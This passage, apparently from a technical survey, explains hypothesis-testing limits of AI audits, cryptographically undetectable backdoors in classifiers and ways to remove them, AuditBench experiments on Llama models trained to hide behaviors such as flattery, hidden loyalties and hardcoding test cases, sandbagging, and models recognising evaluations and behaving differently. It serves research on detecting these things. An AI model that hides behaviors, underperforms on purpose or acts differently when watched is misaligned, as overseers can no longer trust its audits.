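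Hopkins also suggested a more general version: if the advantage is bounded up to degree $D$, a test takes roughly $n^{D}$ time. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues refuted it in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025). They hid the values of a secret polynomial in a random-looking graph and shuffled the vertices. Every small set of edges looks exactly like coin flips, so the advantage is zero up to a degree close to $n$, and the conjecture implies that a test takes nearly exponential time. But methods for decoding error-correcting codes can recover a polynomial from very noisy values. A tester who tries every way of choosing about $\log n$ special vertices and runs such a decoder on each choice needs only $n^{O(\log n)}$ time, called quasi-polynomial, which is still slow but far faster than the conjecture implies.

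That left open whether a polynomial-time test could do the same under Hopkins's conditions. Buhai and colleagues had such a test for rectangular tables, whose rows and columns stand for different things, as in an auditor's table of outputs and measurements. Hopkins's conjecture doesn't cover these tables, though researchers often apply the method to them.

Mao settled the remaining case in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (July 2026). Each vertex of Mao's graph has a hidden list of bits, and a random rule decides each edge from the lists of its two endpoints. The advantage is exactly zero up to a degree that can grow as any chosen power of $\log n$. Yet a test that takes time proportional to the number of possible edges distinguishes the graph from a random one, even if noise has replaced a small constant share of the edges.

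Mao's test works as follows.

1. Choose a small set of anchor vertices, of the order of $\log n$, and about $\sqrt n$ other vertices.
2. For each of the others, record as bits which anchors it is joined to.
3. Multiply these bits together in every group up to a certain size, and write the products in a column.
4. Use Gaussian elimination to check whether some of the columns add up to zero, modulo 2.

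In a random graph, the columns are almost never linearly dependent. In the altered graph, each bit is the value of a low-degree polynomial, and so is each product of a few bits. These polynomials form a low-dimensional space, so any set of columns larger than that dimension must be dependent. Noise corrupts many columns, but enough are left unchanged that a dependence remains. The conjecture's noise condition was supposed to exclude algebraic tests of this kind.

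An auditor is unlikely to meet anything like either graph by accident. Buhai and colleagues also built a simpler example, a pair of distributions over matrices that the largest eigenvalue tells apart despite noise, even though the advantage tends to zero up to a degree of about $n^{1/3}$. The clean matrix's entries are not independent, so the example lies outside the conjecture, but it does show that low-degree polynomials don't capture every eigenvalue test. The argument with 97th powers worked because one eigenvalue was a fixed percentage above the rest, and no low power can separate two nearly equal eigenvalues.

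The counterexamples matter most to somebody who wants to hide a behavior. A bounded advantage doesn't guarantee that efficient tests will miss the behavior, since an auditor may find an algebraic test like Mao's. Years of attempts haven't closed the gap in sparse PCA, and Goldwasser and colleagues rely on the hardness of that problem to hide a backdoor in a simple kind of neural network. Because of the counterexamples, Choi and colleagues treat their low-degree bounds as proof that low-degree tests can't achieve strong separation, but only as conjectural evidence about other efficient tests.

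### What a vanishing advantage proves

Some conclusions do not depend on a conjecture. In *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic*, Hsieh, Kane and colleagues (2026) asked what follows if the advantage tends to zero and noise has replaced or blurred a constant share of the altered data.

The strongest result is for a list of $n$ yes-or-no values whose order carries no information. If the advantage tends to zero for polynomials up to a degree of order $\log n$, no test can tell the noisy list from a clean one, even with unlimited computing time. Because order doesn't matter, the only useful fact about the list is how many values are "yes". Low-degree polynomials determine the broad shape of that number's distribution, and noise smooths away any finer detail.

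For lists of real numbers, they rule out any test based on polynomials of degree up to about $\log n/\log\log n$ whose values don't depend on the order of the entries. The test may use these values in any way, so the result covers the threshold tests that a bounded advantage does not rule out.

Their result for $n\times n$ matrices applies to a relative of sparse PCA, in which the auditor sees a large symmetric table of noise with a weak pattern added on $\ell$ of its rows and columns. In a table with 10,000 rows and a pattern on 40 of them, exhaustive search needs a signal strength of about 6 and the known efficient methods need about 40, ignoring logarithmic factors. A signal of strength 16 is therefore strong enough for exhaustive search but too weak for the known efficient methods. The advantage tends to zero for signals that scale in this way, so Hsieh and colleagues' theorem rules out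 any test based on a subgraph count. Such a count multiplies the entries along a small fixed shape, such as a triangle, and adds up the products over the whole table.

The pattern's size must stay fixed as the table grows. Covering eigenvalue tests would require patterns with about $\log n$ vertices, and Hsieh and colleagues say technical obstacles still prevent this.

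## Backdoors with cryptographic guarantees

The secret directions and weak signals described so far lie in a model's outputs, but a dishonest trainer can also hide them in its weights. The trainer can also hide a behavior so well that no feasible search over test inputs will find it. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that buys a loan model from an outside company. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but the company may have trained the model to approve any application that contains a small secret change, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The company could then sell that change to applicants.

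### What "undetectable" means

In the 2022 paper, a backdoor consists of two procedures. The first trains a model and also returns a secret key. The second uses the key to alter any input slightly so that the model's decision flips. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient auditor can tell the resulting models from those of an honest training procedure. "Efficient" means that the auditor's computing time grows at most polynomially with a security parameter $n$, which sets the length of the key. The auditor's advantage,

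$$\Big|\Pr[\text{auditor flags an altered model}]-\Pr[\text{auditor flags a clean model}]\Big|,$$

has to be negligible, which means that as $n$ grows it shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$.

Black-box undetectability is this guarantee against an auditor who can query the model on inputs of their choice. White-box undetectability is the same guarantee against an auditor who has the complete model, including its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a version for auditors who get only averages, which requires every statistical query in a chosen set to have nearly the same average for both kinds of model.

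All three definitions compare what two training procedures tend to produce. They are meant for a buyer who has only the model the company delivered, since an auditor with a trusted copy of the model can compare the files.

Suppose an investigator can see the backdoor at work by requesting altered versions of as many inputs as desired. The backdoor is non-replicable if these examples give the investigator essentially no help in producing a new pair of similar inputs that the model treats differently. The definition compares the investigator with someone who has only the model, because small changes can fool many models even without a backdoor.

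### A twin that no test input exposes

The first theorem is that, if one-way functions exist, every classifier has a backdoored version, and no efficient auditor without the key can find even one input on which the two differ. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on such functions existing.

The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored model behaves differently from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so inputs must be long enough to hold one. An auditor who found such an input without the key would have forged a signature, and signature schemes that make forgery computationally infeasible exist if one-way functions exist.

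It follows that the two models' average scores differ by at most a negligible amount. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the models give different outputs on an input from the audit distribution. Anyone could draw one input and offer it as a point of difference. This takes almost no time and succeeds with probability $\varepsilon$, so by the theorem $\varepsilon$ is negligible. The average of any score between 0 and 1 differs between the models by at most $\varepsilon$. This holds even for scores that no computer could evaluate, and for every audit distribution that people can sample from efficiently without the key.

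Choosing the inputs doesn't help either. As long as the twin has given the same answers as the original would, the auditor will ask both models the same next question. To get a different answer, the auditor would have to write an input on which the models differ, and the theorem rules that out. An auditor who could choose applicants identified the secret parity with 41 of them, but every decision in that case depended on the secret, and almost none do here.

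A valid signature, unlike a randomly placed trigger, can be common in use even if it never appears in an audit, because the key's owner can produce triggered inputs at will.

The theorem also limits what tests can establish about robustness. Suppose the original model is perfectly robust, meaning no small change to an input flips its decision. The backdoored version will pass all the same tests, yet the owner of the key can flip its decision on any input with a small change.

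An auditor with white-box access could find the signature check by reading the weights, because the 2022 construction doesn't hide it. The auditor still couldn't produce a new triggered input, even with a collection of existing ones, because a signature on one message doesn't help in signing another. This makes the backdoor non-replicable.

In most versions of the backdoor, the bank could not erase it by training the model further on its own data. That data contains no valid signatures, so the check always fails and the training never alters it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove more generally that every neural network has an equivalent of similar size that gradient descent leaves unchanged, whatever the training objective. The equivalent network has enough redundancy that no change to a single weight affects any output, so every gradient is zero. A buyer who tried to fine-tune such a network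 would soon notice that the training had no effect.

### When the weights look random

The second theorem gives white-box undetectability, but only for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer. In the first kind, a network with $m$ neurons decides by the sign of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big).$$

Training determines only the output weights $w_i$. The vectors $g_i$ and the offsets $b_i$ are drawn at random and then stay fixed. In a network without a backdoor, the $g_i$ come from a standard Gaussian distribution. This method is called random Fourier features.

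An auditor can treat the weights of such a network as a dataset. Each neuron contributes one vector $g_i$, so a network with $d$ inputs and $m$ neurons provides $m$ points in $d$-dimensional space. In the backdoored network, the points come from Gaussian pancakes, the thin parallel layers that are hard to tell from an ordinary Gaussian cloud if continuous LWE is hard. Because of where the layers lie, adding one secret vector to any input flips the sign of nearly every cosine, which flips the decision.

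The proof turns any detector of backdoored networks into a solver for continuous LWE. The solver takes points of unknown origin, uses them as the vectors $g_i$, trains the output weights honestly, and runs the detector on the finished network. A working detector would therefore also solve the worst-case lattice problems behind continuous LWE. A wider network doesn't help the auditor, because the pancakes remain hard to detect with any polynomial number of points.

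The dishonest trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The guarantee therefore holds even if the auditor also receives the training data and the random numbers.

For any constant $c$, there is a version of the secret vector that changes only $d^{1/c}$ of the $d$ inputs, but the layers then occupy only that many dimensions. With 10,000 inputs and $c=2$, the trigger changes 100 inputs, and its secrecy depends on a lattice problem in about 100 dimensions instead of 10,000.

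This backdoor is easy to replicate. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the secret vector, which works on every other input.

The second kind of network uses ReLU neurons, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. In the backdoored version, their weights have slightly more variance along one secret sparse direction. Detecting the backdoor is a sparse PCA problem, with neurons in place of outputs. A wider network does help the auditor here. With the numbers from the earlier sparse-PCA example, the test of single variances would need a layer of 368,000 neurons.

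Most practical networks have many layers, all of them trained, so Goldwasser and colleagues call these results a proof of concept. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the sparse-PCA guarantee to pre-trained image classifiers, but it compares the altered model with a copy of the original that has random noise added to its weights.

### Unlimited computing time

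Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, object that the lattice-based backdoor gives its owner no real advantage. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with observing that people without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that are more effective than the secret one.

The detection theorem holds despite this objection, and together they imply that clean networks of this kind are just as easy to fool as backdoored ones. Anyone can check whether a small change flips a decision. If a method for finding such changes worked noticeably better on backdoored networks than on clean ones, it would be a detector, which the theorem rules out.

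Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result of their own in which the owner does have an advantage. It covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

1. The first layer is a fixed matrix of random Gaussian numbers that compresses $n$ inputs into a smaller number $m$.
2. The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that they neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
3. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, like the brightness values of pixels.

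This backdoor does the opposite of the 2022 backdoors. Its secret vector changes every number in the input but barely changes the model's output. The owner can take any input and produce a different one with nearly the same output. A system that compares images by their embeddings would wrongly match the two. Without the secret, no efficient method can find any pair of inputs whose outputs are nearly as close, assuming that worst-case lattice problems are hard.

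The strength of the backdoor is the smallest distance between outputs that an outsider can efficiently achieve, divided by the distance the owner can achieve. It is at least of order

$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\;\beta},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\beta$ measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. With 10,000 inputs and a first layer of 100 neurons, $2^{n/m}$ is about $10^{30}$. Depth can use this up quickly. With a common type of neuron, each layer may increase $\beta$ by a factor of 100. If every layer did, the guarantee would be empty after about 14 layers.

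Their result on detection uses the total variation distance, which is the largest advantage that any test could have, even with unlimited computing time. Between clean and backdoored networks, including all their weights, this distance is at most

$$\tilde O\big(\sqrt{m/n}\big),$$

where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are left out. The bound tends to zero as the first layer compresses its inputs more strongly.

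An auditor with unlimited time could find the secret vector by trying all $2^n$ candidates, but this would not prove that the matrix was backdoored, because an honest random matrix almost always has vectors that work too. With so many candidates, a few would reach the required degree of compression by chance. The hard part of the proof is showing that the number of such vectors varies little from one random matrix to the next. A backdoored matrix is more likely to be one with many of them, so large variations would help an auditor detect the backdoor.

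The distance isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense. Bogdanov and colleagues describe an efficient test that gets an advantage of order $\sqrt{m/n}$ by summing the squares of the first layer's weights. For 10,000 inputs and 100 neurons, the sum averages one million in a clean network, with a standard deviation of about 1,400. In a backdoored network, it averages about 100 less, which gives the test an advantage of 2.8 percentage points. A single network has only one first-layer weight matrix, so querying it further provides no new evidence. An auditor who suspected that a company had backdoored all its networks independently would need about 2,200 of them to get both error rates down to 5%.

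The paper's demonstration is weaker than its theorem. It uses 784-pixel images of clothing and a first layer of 256 neurons, so the matrix compresses the input only about threefold. By the same calculation, a test using only the sum of squares would have an advantage of about 16 percentage points. The paper leaves the exact distance for such sizes to future work.

Bogdanov and colleagues also discuss 2024 work by Kalavasis and colleagues that achieves white-box undetectability for a class of neural networks and language models. The method uses program obfuscation, which is still far from practical, and the honest models in the comparison must also contain obfuscated circuits.

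### Smoothing the inputs

A buyer who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the model on many noisy copies of each input and averaging the results. If the model's outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the smoothed model $\tilde f$ satisfies

$$\big|\tilde f(x)-\tilde f(x')\big|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-x'\|.$$

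This holds for any model, however malicious its trainer, and it prevents small changes to the input from having large effects. Smoothing can reduce accuracy, but if the true function changes by at most $L$ per unit distance and the inputs are spread uniformly over some region, it adds at most $2L\sigma\sqrt d$ to the average error. The buyer can also measure the smoothed model's accuracy directly.

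Smoothing takes more computation. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 74,000 runs per decision are enough to compute the smoothed output to within 0.01, with a 5% risk of a larger error. About 740 runs are enough to compute it to within 0.1 at the same risk.

The guarantee is also weak at realistic sizes. In an example from the 2022 paper, the true function changes slowly, smoothing at most triples the error, and moving the output by more than a quarter requires changing on the order of $\sqrt d$ inputs. With the theorem's constants and a model whose error is 5%, the model would need about 9 billion yes-or-no inputs before the bound ruled out moving the output that far by changing just one. An attacker who knows $\sigma$ can also plan for larger changes.

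Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) also point out, in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, that a dishonest trainer who wants to harm one applicant can make the model wrong on that applicant and everyone similar. These people are so few that the model's overall accuracy barely changes. Smoothing the model's answers over similar applicants would then average many wrong answers.

### Certifying the random numbers

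In both the white-box theorem of 2022 and the 2026 theorem, the trainer can tamper only with random numbers. A buyer who could be sure that these were drawn correctly would be safe from both backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to ensure this: the buyer can supply the numbers, the trainer can prove that they were drawn correctly, or several servers can generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one server is honest. In each case the trainer must also prove that the rest of the training followed the agreed procedure, and this proof takes considerably more work than the training itself.

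This protects a buyer who is only renting computing power and can specify the data and the algorithm. A buyer who relies on the company's expertise can't specify them, so the company could choose a training procedure that produces a backdoor and prove that it had followed the procedure exactly.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In their 2024 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues explain how a buyer might clean a model that can't be tested for backdoors. They borrow the analogy of handwashing, which removes germs without detecting them and does no harm if there are none. Their approach builds on methods from the 1980s for correcting programs that give wrong answers on some inputs.

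As a simple case, suppose the correct decisions in the loan example with 40 attributes follow a parity, and a company supplies a model that is right for 95% of random applicants but may have a backdoor for some of the rest. To decide on a real applicant, the bank makes up a random applicant $u$ and a second one who has a "yes" exactly where $u$ and the real applicant differ. The correct decision is to approve the real applicant if the correct decisions on the two made-up applicants are the same.

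Each made-up applicant, taken alone, is completely random, so the model has a 5% chance of being wrong about each one, whoever the real applicant is. A pair therefore gives the right answer at least 90% of the time. With a majority vote over 25 pairs, the chance of a wrong decision is below one in a million, although the bank never learns whether there was a backdoor.

The general definition of security, which doesn't involve triggers, requires the cleaned model to have nearly the same distribution no matter which accurate model the company supplied. An attacker's choices then have almost no influence on the result. The distribution must also be one that the buyer would trust, such as the one honest training would produce.

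One method works when the inputs are independent, uniformly random bits and the true labels are close to a sum of parities with large weights. Any accurate model must correlate noticeably with the same parities, so the buyer can find them by running the Goldreich–Levin algorithm on the suspect model, then estimate their weights from trusted data. In some cases, including shallow decision trees, this is faster than learning a clean model from scratch.

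A second method works when the true labels are close to a linear function of $n$ numerical features. To label an input, the buyer picks two other points on a straight line through it, each of which looks like an ordinary random input on its own. The buyer runs the model on both points, extrapolates from the two outputs to the original input, and takes the median result over many such pairs. The number of runs doesn't depend on $n$, whereas learning the function from scratch takes at least on the order of $n$ samples.

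Extending the line magnifies errors. To guarantee an error of at most $\delta$ on every input, the basic method needs a model whose error is at most $\delta/20n$ on most inputs, where $n$ is the number of features. With 1,000 features, a buyer who wants every price to be right to within $100 needs a model that is nearly always right to within half a cent. An attacker can also choose where in the $100 margin the answer falls. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a refined version magnifies errors somewhat less and prevents the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down.

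Both methods need an accurate model to start with, which the buyer can check by measuring the model's average error on a modest number of trusted examples. The important assumption is that the true labels are close to a function of the right kind. Goldwasser and colleagues know of no general condition for when cleaning is possible, and they call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real systems.

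### Checking each input as it arrives

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which the defender has the model's weights and checks inputs while the model is in use.

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution and a clean model $f$ from a known class.
2. Chance draws a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered model $f^*$ from the same class that differs from $f$ at $x^*$ but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
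4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender has an advantage over an auditor who tests before release, because the defender can see the trigger when it is used. The attacker is at a disadvantage because the trigger is chosen at random. If the attacker could choose it, the defender would have no way to tell which of the two models was the original. Because the trigger is random, the game does not cover the signature-based backdoor, whose triggers essentially never occur by chance.

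With unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. The defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\Big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\Big),$$

where $\Theta$ stands for a constant factor. The defender can be nearly sure of winning exactly when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/\mathrm{VC}$.

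The defender wins by relearning the model. From a batch of about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs and the model's outputs on them, the defender predicts what the model should do on the input being checked. A batch of this size usually contains no input on which the clean and backdoored models differ, so the prediction usually matches the clean model. The defender repeats this with fresh batches, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the model's output. For example, suppose the model is a weighted sum of 999 features with a cutoff, which has a VC dimension of 1,000, and the backdoor affects one input in a million ($\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$). Each batch then has about 200,000 inputs, and the defender wins at least about 98.5% of the time.

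If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, this defense is efficient too. Some classes allow a much faster defense. For decision trees whose yes-or-no inputs are set by coin flips, the defender only has to count the branching points the input passes. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 endpoints, and the altered tree differs from the clean one on at most a $2^{-60}$ fraction of inputs. If the trigger passed fewer than 30 branching points in both trees, their outputs would differ on a larger fraction of inputs than that. A random input passes 30 or more in the clean tree with probability below one in a million, so the trigger must almost always pass at least 30 in the altered tree. The defender therefore rejects every input that does.

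Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient defense against backdoors is impossible for general programs, represented as polynomial-size Boolean circuits, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs that behave identically. The attacker changes the model's decision on one of the $2^n$ possible inputs. Even with the whole model and that input, a polynomial-time defender can detect the backdoor only negligibly better than by guessing.

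The proof goes from the clean model to the altered one in two steps, through an intermediate model that behaves exactly like the clean one but stores its answer to the trigger separately. Obfuscation hides that difference. The altered model stores the opposite answer, and the defender can't tell which answer is right because the clean model's decisions look random to anyone without its key. With unlimited computing time, the defender would win almost every time, since $\varepsilon$ is far below $1/\mathrm{VC}$.

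Much is still unknown about the classes of functions between decision trees and general circuits. Christiano and colleagues ask whether efficient defense is possible for circuits whose depth grows only as the logarithm of the number of inputs. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn these circuits from examples, so an efficient defense could not rely on learning them this way.

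## Language models trained to hide a behavior

The backdoors in the last section are hard to find because finding them would mean breaking a cryptographic scheme. Auditors of real language models have practiced on behaviors without that protection, which researchers create by fine-tuning a model to show a behavior and then training it further to deny having it. An auditor who misses one of these behaviors has searched badly or too briefly. The proven lower bounds don't explain the miss, and finding the behavior wouldn't refute them, because they concern cryptographically hidden backdoors.

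*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest set of such models, which are copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to hide one of 14 behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others need a particular context. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally, and another leans slightly toward Russia's interests when discussing policy.

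The researchers instilled each behavior by training models on either example conversations that displayed it or 40,000 invented documents that described it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the conversation-trained models confessed on about 9% of test prompts and the document-trained ones on about 51%. The researchers then trained the models not to confess. The milder version of this training used only examples of evasive answers, while the stricter one, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also penalized confessions. With fourteen behaviors, two ways of instilling them and two ways of suppressing confessions, the researchers produced 56 models.

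The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always set the model's instructions and chat with it, and in most runs it had one extra tool. It had to submit ten guesses after writing 25,000 tokens, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 attempts per set.

This scoring differs from the hypothesis test that the theorems describe. The benchmark mainly measures whether an auditor can think of the right hypothesis. All 56 models have a hidden behavior, so the results include no false-alarm rate. Wrong guesses are not penalized either, so an agent that knew the list of 14 behaviors could name ten at random and include the right one 71% of the time, more often than the tested agent did with any set of tools.

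### What each set of tools found

| Added to ordinary chat | Type of access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Chosen prompts | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, one prompt at a time | Chosen prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Text completion in bulk | Chosen prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling in bulk | Chosen prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling in bulk | Chosen prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of a fixed set of test conversations | Fixed prompts | 30.9% |
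| Steering toward honesty | Internals | 22.3% |
| Four other white-box tools, on average | Internals | about 39% |

None of the agent's tools gave it an average. The closest was a fixed set of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program. Petri expanded 106 standard instructions into about 318 conversations with each model and scored them for concerning or bizarre behavior. The agent could read summaries of the 50 that scored highest. Most of the instructions set up opportunities for sabotage, which few of the hidden behaviors involve. The summaries helped with one behavior, deferring to users who are wrong, which the agent identified in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 without them. But the agent came to rely on the summaries and questioned the models about a third as often. It identified an excessive concern for animal welfare in 37 attempts, compared with 60 when it could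 only chat with the models.

The researchers used averages to check that the training had worked. For each model, they generated 50 scenarios designed to bring out its behavior and counted the responses that clearly displayed it. All 56 models showed their behavior more strongly than the original Llama did. An auditor who knows what to count and which prompts to send can therefore detect a hidden behavior with a simple average.

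Comparing rates across training methods also helped to trace a behavior that nobody had planted. A language model's review of 11,060 of the agent's transcripts revealed that some models went on to write the user's next message after finishing their own. Sheshadri and colleagues then found this in 2,240 transcripts, all but five of them from KTO-trained models. The cause was a mistake in the KTO training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment.

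### Prompts written by the hundred

The three most successful tools all change how the auditor prompts the model. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's message instead of its own. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. All three require more control than a chat window offers, but not access to the model's weights.

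The tools made no difference when the agent had to write every prompt itself. In two-thirds of the attempts that offered text completion, the agent never used it. With prefilling, the agent often made the model start with words the model would probably have chosen anyway. In the bulk versions, a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, ran them and returned the answers. These versions raised the success rate by 16 to 23 percentage points.

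User sampling, in which the model writes the user's messages, was especially good at finding the model that favors Anthropic researchers. The agent rarely identified this behavior through chat alone, and no white-box tool helped. Under user sampling, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and it identified the favoritism in 15 of 16 attempts on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one, both with the milder training against confession. The effect resembles importance sampling, because few test prompts would have mentioned working at Anthropic, but the model's own prompts often did.

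### Reading the internals

Two of the white-box tools steer the model by adding a vector to its activations, one toward honesty and the other toward the state it is in when forced to begin a confession. The other three convert activations into a form people can read. A sparse autoencoder breaks them into labelled features. The logit lens shows which words the model rates most likely partway through its computation. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in plain text.

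These tools sometimes indicated the right subject. One model is skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. When auditing the document-trained version of this model with the milder second round, the agent identified the behavior in one of 16 attempts using chat alone. It succeeded eight times with the sparse autoencoder, which listed features related to AI governance, and 14 times with the activation oracle. It succeeded 15 times each with bulk prefilling and bulk text completion, neither of which uses the model's internals.

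On average, the five white-box tools left the overall success rate almost unchanged. They raised it from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the milder second round of training, hardly changed it on the corresponding conversation-trained models, and lowered it by three to four percentage points on KTO-trained models. Steering toward honesty accounts for much of the poor result, because the steered models often reported faults they did not have and the agent wasted effort investigating them.

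More access can make an auditing agent do worse, even though in theory it can ignore whatever is useless. The agent did 13 points worse with the honesty tool than with chat alone, although the tool returned the model's ordinary answer next to the steered one. Sheshadri and colleagues call this kind of failure the tool-to-agent gap, and it also occurs when the evidence is good. For a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases, the sparse autoencoder listed features about the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behavior.

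### Training that made behaviors harder to find

The agent's success depended about as much on how a model acquired its behavior as on which tools the agent had. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on document-trained models with the milder second round, but in 22.2% on conversation-trained models with KTO. On the latter, the hardest group, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and the best did 2.1 percentage points better.

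The success rate of bulk text completion, the top result in the table, also depends on how the model was trained. It was 86.6% on document-trained models with the milder second round and 82.6% on those with KTO. The overall rate was 58.0%, so the rate on conversation-trained models must have been only about 31%. A model that learned its behavior from documents tends to reproduce those documents when asked to continue a text. An auditor of a commercial model doesn't know which group it resembles, if any, so Sheshadri and colleagues advise testing auditing tools on models trained in many different ways.

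### Why these behaviors can be found

The lower bounds in earlier sections depend on the secret being drawn from an enormous family whose members have almost nothing in common, such as the trillion possible subsets in the loan model. AuditBench has 14 behaviors, each of which can be described in a sentence. An auditor with the list could test for all of them in 700 conversations, using 50 scenarios per behavior. A list of everything a developer might worry about would be longer, but still far shorter than a trillion items, and one query about flattery also gives information about several related behaviors.

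Fine-tuned models can also reveal what triggers their hidden behavior. The model that favors Anthropic researchers could describe the users who trigger it, because it had learned from conversations with them. A model with a signature-based backdoor can't reveal its trigger, because it doesn't contain the secret key needed to generate it.

The 22% success rate therefore applies to one agent with a small budget. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better use of the same tools would raise their figures, and that the gap between tools and agents may narrow as agents become more capable. Real problems could also be harder to find than planted ones. Narrow fine-tuning changes a small, fairly readable part of a model's internal representations, while a behavior that developed over all of training might be spread more widely.

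### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that outside auditors need more than the ability to send prompts, according to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026). That paper studied models that secretly favor one beneficiary. On ordinary conversations, their average divergence from the base model stayed below 0.006 nats (a unit of information), and black-box audits found nothing when the auditors didn't know who the beneficiary was.

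Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, is another reason for auditors to want the weights. If a model answers exactly as a less capable one would on every prompt the auditor tries, the auditor can't tell the two apart from their answers. In December 2025 AISI published an auditing game that compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models.

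Auditors with access to a model's internals have had some clear successes. In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams of human auditors discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in its reward. Lamerton and Roger note that sparse autoencoders can recover hidden objectives of this kind, while asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a simple linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a model's activations, can detect when a backdoored model is about to misbehave. Whether such probes would work on a model trained to deceive its auditors is still unknown. Minder and colleagues had an agent compare a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and it inferred the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that could only send prompts. That method requires a copy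 of the original model, which an outside auditor may not have.

AuditBench is evidence in favor of black-box auditing, since its best results came from prompts alone. But it compares particular tools used by one agent, and a second model helped the bulk tools by writing the prompts. The white-box tools also took several rounds of filtering before their output was short and clean enough for the agent to use. Black-box access is enough for behaviors that show in ordinary conversation, such as flattery. It is least reliable when a behavior depends on a condition that no test prompt meets. An auditor with the weights can examine those as well, but this doesn't guarantee detection, as the backdoors based on lattice problems show.

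### When the model recognizes the test

Even when an auditor finds the right question, a model that recognizes the audit can behave differently during it, much as a company might give auditors a different model. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares this to psychology experiments, where people who know they are taking part change their behavior. It warns that a model might deliberately underperform or appear better aligned than it is, to be released or to avoid further training.

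Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. In December 2026, AISI published its findings on pre-release models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs of one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

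Any average from such a test describes behavior under test. Let $a$ be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, $r_s$ its rate of misbehavior in those runs and $r_n$ its rate in the others. The audit measures

$$a\,r_s + (1-a)\,r_n .$$

If the model suspects a test in a share $a'$ of real use, and its two rates are the same there, then the measured rate differs from the real one by

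$$(a-a')(r_s-r_n).$$

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of audit runs but only 10% of deployment runs, the audit will measure a misbehavior rate of about 1.2%, while the rate in deployment is 4.6%. More audit runs would make the 1.2% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 4.6%.

The formula also shows two ways to remove the error. The auditor can make tests so realistic that the model suspects them no more often than it suspects real use, or the developer can train the model to behave the same whether or not it suspects a test. Behaving the same in both cases is called evaluation invariance in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 lacks this property, because a model can consider that it might be in a test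 and still act as it otherwise would.

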